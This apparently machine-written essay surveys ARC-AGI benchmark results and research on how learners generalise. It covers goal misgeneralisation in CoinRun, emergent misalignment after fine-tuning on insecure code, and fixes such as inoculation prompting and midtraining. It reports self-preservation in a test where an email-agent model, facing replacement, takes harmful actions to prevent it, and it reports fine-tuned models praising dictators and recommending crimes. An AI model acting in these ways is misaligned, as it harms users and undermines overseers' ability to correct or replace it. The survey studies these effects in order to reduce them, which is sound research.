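ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with games that have no instructions. At each step the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game, and combines the results across games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A system that eventually wins by trying everything gets a low score, so the score directly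 measures sample efficiency in a new situation.

### From 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation runs an annual contest in which entries must work offline on a budget of about $50 for 120 puzzles. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered, and the best system solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. NVIDIA describes the winner, NVARC, as a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

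Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with a score of 91.25% in the results of 4 December, and that four teams passed the 85% target. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle during the test.

Other entries better show what each kind of prior can do alone. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, comes closest to a pure preference for short descriptions. ARC Prize describes it as a network that trains only on a single puzzle, without pretraining, and searches for the most compact description of it. First prize went to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly refines its answer.

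In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot as an evolutionary search for programs that best compress the examples, guided by built-in detectors for the basic notions the puzzles rely on. It uses no neural network and needs 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. When they combined it with NVARC, the combination did better than either system alone.

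| System | Main source of its bias | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Short descriptions | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | A small network that refines its answers | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | Short programs and built-in notions | | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Pretraining and fine-tuning | | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | All of the above except refinement | | 31.53% |
| Fields Model | | | 91.25% |

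The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Still, the scores suggest that a preference for short descriptions is enough to solve surprisingly many puzzles with no training data, but only up to a point. AlexNot's higher score on the harder test might come from its built-in concepts, but it also searches differently, so this is only a guess.

The jump to 91.25% is evidence that solving such puzzles doesn't require the largest models, since every winning system runs offline. It isn't evidence against pretraining, because contestants can start from a pretrained open model, as NVARC did. It also doesn't show that hand-built knowledge caused the improvement.

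### Limited data and ample computing power

Sutton's argument works best when data grow along with computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, studied training with fixed data and unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of text, close to Patel's estimate of the number of words an adult has taken in.

Repeating the text and enlarging the network helped at first, but the network eventually overfitted. Preventing this required a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped further. They estimated that very large networks trained with all these measures would need about a fifth as much data as their baseline did. This supports relying on computing power, but the extra computing power kept helping only after they strengthened a simple prior, the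 penalty on large weights. A fivefold saving is also far smaller than the ratio of 50,000 or more that Patel calculated for an adult.

Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, tackled the same problem with a small transformer, trained from random weights for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model used only about 1,000 puzzles and learned a separate set of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2, about as many as the Tiny Recursive Model.

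The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to those puzzles. This is legitimate, because a person also sees the examples, but it means the network had to train again for new puzzles. Vakde also points out that every concept in the test puzzles appears in the training puzzles. The result therefore shows that a transformer can recombine concepts it has met in very few examples, but not that it could acquire an unfamiliar one.

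Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by the end of 2026. The previous year's winner started from a pretrained model about 50 times as large. So at least for these puzzles, better methods have replaced a good deal of pretraining.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of memory

In the spring of 2026, the language models GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) and Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, the best verified score was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

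In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that surrounds a model and determines what information it keeps between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

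| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Astra used the same weights in both runs, so neither a better prior nor more training can explain the 37-point gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. A player who keeps forgetting why she made her last move has to keep working out the rules again, which uses up actions. OpenAI had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could retain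 its reasoning.

However, Constantin's title goes too far. With the same standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a bigger difference than the one between harnesses. Constantin rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since this mixes the effect of the model with that of the harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, though the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

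These results are the strongest evidence for general methods and scale. Nobody wrote the rules of these games into Astra, yet it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the score covers only what happens inside a new game, not the enormous amount of text a model trained on first. The results therefore show that scale can produce a learner that adapts as quickly as a person, but not that it can do so with as little prior experience.

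### Combining all three

Astra's behavior in the games also fits the idea behind Solomonoff induction. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for how things worked and its own shorthand for tracking them. It had evidently learned to use something like short programs, though no one had built in a search for them.

Other systems build that search around a pretrained model. Poetiq's solver for the earlier puzzles has GPT-5.2 write a program for each task, then runs it, checks it and repairs the errors, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3, gives the model a procedure patterned on physics. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects, then writes the game's rules as a program, tests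 it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Schema combines all three answers because people designed the procedure, the hypotheses are programs, and a large pretrained model proposes them.

With the Schema harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% without it. Some of the gain may come from designing the harness with those games available, and from replaying low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better score. But the improvement is too large to dismiss. Schema builds in a general procedure for forming and testing hypotheses, which is very different from building in knowledge of particular games.

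More specific help can make an agent worse. Earlier in 2026, Tufa Labs, which later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, entered an agent that writes its own code and runs on an open model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made this agent worse, and that the team attributed its gains to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text. Astra then reached 99.9% on games outside the public set with no harness like Schema, only a better memory. Schema's procedure raised Sol's score by about 80 points, but could have added almost nothing to Astra's score with the adapter.

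## When the favoured solution is not the intended one

When the training data fit both the intended rule and another one, the learner's bias determines which one it learns. The training score is the same either way, so the difference shows only in situations where the two rules lead to different actions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. The coin always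 lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its success rate alone could hide this, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

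Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to "go to the wall" rather than "run to the right", by letting it pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had generalised differently from the same training.

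In a second game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

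An exact Bayesian learner would need very few levels with a moved coin. Suppose its prior favours "run right" over "get the coin" by 1,000 to 1, and each of these levels favours "get the coin" by 9 to 1. Four of them would shift the odds to about 6.6 to 1 for the coin, even among 100,000 ordinary levels. A network trained to raise its average reward depends more on how common these levels are.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. Levels where the agent goes to the wrong place have high regret, so the agent trains on them more often. In a maze game, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the unintended one.

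### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The two goals confused in the CoinRun levels were easy to identify afterwards, but few people would have predicted what Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

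In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to 8 selected questions and 6% of answers to a pre-registered set of 48. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues had picked the 8 questions for showing interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better guide to how widespread the effect was.

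*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control data sets that used the same coding tasks. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither data set made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

One explanation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a learner has three hypotheses about the assistant it is imitating, with priors invented for this example. Under the first, the assistant is helpful and writes insecure code unasked one time in twenty, while under the other two it always does so. Under all three, it writes insecure code on request.

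| Hypothesis | Prior | After ten unrequested examples | After ten requested examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | almost 0% | 98.9% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Malicious everywhere | 1% | 91% | 1% |

The unrequested examples rule out the helpful assistant but fit the other two equally well, so the odds between those two stay at the prior 10 to 1. If we swapped their priors, the learner would end up malicious only in code. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence that language models favour the broad solution.

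### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to the summary in Mai and Kaczér's *ContextLift* (2026), they found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites work in which a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its original answers, allowed training to produce narrow misalignment without the general kind. The narrow solution is therefore within the network's support, and the preference for the general one is a soft bias.

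The order in which models learn seems to conflict with this. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that models learned most of the task before they became broadly misaligned. On average, they had learned 93% of it by the last checkpoint that showed no statistically significant misalignment. Stopping there is a simple remedy that keeps most of the task performance, although a small amount of misalignment could still go undetected.

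Nadaf's results suggest that the broad change may begin before it is visible in a model's answers. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, slightly more than a first step on the same code with an educational purpose did. But this difference did not appear in the answers the model gave after 375 steps. With the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version. "Easier" may also mean that the broad solution takes a smaller change to the weights, in which case it would not have to appear first.

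### When the effect appears

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. That threshold seems specific to insecure code. Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on bad legal, medical or security advice, and 34% to 38% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the same model was fine-tuned on insecure code, only 5.3% were.

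The format of fine-tuning data affects emergent misalignment, as does its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did.

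Some findings also depend on how researchers measure the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 data sets and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways, which makes a single percentage a poor basis for comparing studies.

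### Does the prior predict new cases?

As critics of Bayesian psychology objected, one can always find a prior that fits a known result. For example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model somehow perceives malicious intent in these answers. That may be true, but probably few people would have predicted it.

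Li, Dai and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would give more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to its training questions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from the average of the training questions. After fine-tuning, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the answers across 12 combinations of model and data. This looks like generalisation by similarity, as with a smooth kernel. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning just switches on a general evil persona.

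The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers averaged answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported only the best layer of each network. For small rewordings of the same question, distance predicted almost nothing. If a data set causes misalignment, the method predicts where it will appear, but it does not predict which data sets will cause it.

In a broader test, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, 2026) trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed.

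| Forecast of the changes after fine-tuning | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

The first row suggests that the models share a bias, although two of the three are versions of the same model. The last two rows suggest that nobody can yet describe that bias well enough to predict well from it. For instance, training for cooperation made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology.

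More direct tests change the bias itself. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found directions in a model's internal activity that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the first intervention also removed the narrow behaviour training was meant to teach, so the experiment does not explain why the model learns the broad solution rather than the narrow one.

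*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned data in an artificial model's pretraining. This hardly affected how far misalignment spread from easy tasks, but for a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure code made some checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. What a model has learned beforehand therefore matters, but its effect can change direction during pretraining. The explanation by prior has passed some real tests, but training another model on a new data set is still the most reliable way to find out what effect the data will have.

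### Adding data that rule out the unwanted rule

The CoinRun remedy also works for language models, but only if the added examples conflict with the unintended rule the model would otherwise learn. Developers often add ordinary questions, paired with good answers, to the training data. These examples rule out "always misbehave", but not "misbehave whenever the conversation resembles the harmful examples".

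Dubiński and colleagues showed that models can learn this conditional rule. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even after training on a mixture with 90% insecure code. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code format.

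Mai and Kaczér's method, ContextLift, targets the conditional rule. It takes sentences from the fine-tuning data that describe the user's situation and adds them to ordinary questions that have good answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on the three kinds of bad advice.

| Safety data added | Unrelated questions | The same, after a sentence from the training domain | Requests for advice in that domain |
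|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34–38% | 63–75% | 91–98% |
| Ordinary | 2–6% | 19–58% | 94–99% |
| ContextLift | 1–6% | 3–13% | 93–99% |

The last column shows that the model still learned the narrow task, including giving bad advice, so the method limits how far the effects of harmful training spread but doesn't make that training harmless. Sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the improvement. The network had apparently learned partly from the mere presence of an opening sentence, which would have been hard to guess from the content of the data.

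### Changing the starting model

Adding counterexamples requires some idea of which wrong rule the model might learn. Another approach is to change what the model favours before fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions.

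The same method also reduced harmful actions in a more serious test, in which a model working as an email agent learns that its company may replace it and could do harm to prevent this. Documents explaining the intended values, followed by fine-tuning, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

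*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is easy to undo. Its models chose ships for trading voyages, either by following a charter or by maximising profit. After reading 190 million tokens about the charter, a model fine-tuned on 8,192 examples that fitted both motives followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of those examples (2%) favoured profit instead, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

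As in CoinRun, where 2% of the levels was enough to correct a harmful bias, a small share of the examples had a large effect here: 2% was enough to override a useful bias. A soft bias should ideally give way to exceptional examples when they are right. But it can also give way to mistaken ones, so developers who rely on a better starting model still have to keep them out of the later training.

### Changing the training context

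Inoculation prompting leaves the harmful answers in the data but adds an instruction that accounts for them. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then left it out when testing the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other data sets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. They argue that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. The educational control works in the same way, since a helpful assistant would write insecure code if asked to for a class.

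The conditional rule still fits all the data, because every harmful example comes with the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless system prompts, such as one telling the model to be truth-seeking, could bring misalignment back. The educational control has the same weakness in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing.

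Training a model on its own answers helps reduce misalignment. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers when the model had been trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. This lowered misalignment outside the training domain from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation prompting did. Testing such models only on standard questions is like testing the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the far right. The tests also need prompts that resemble the ones that came with the harmful examples.
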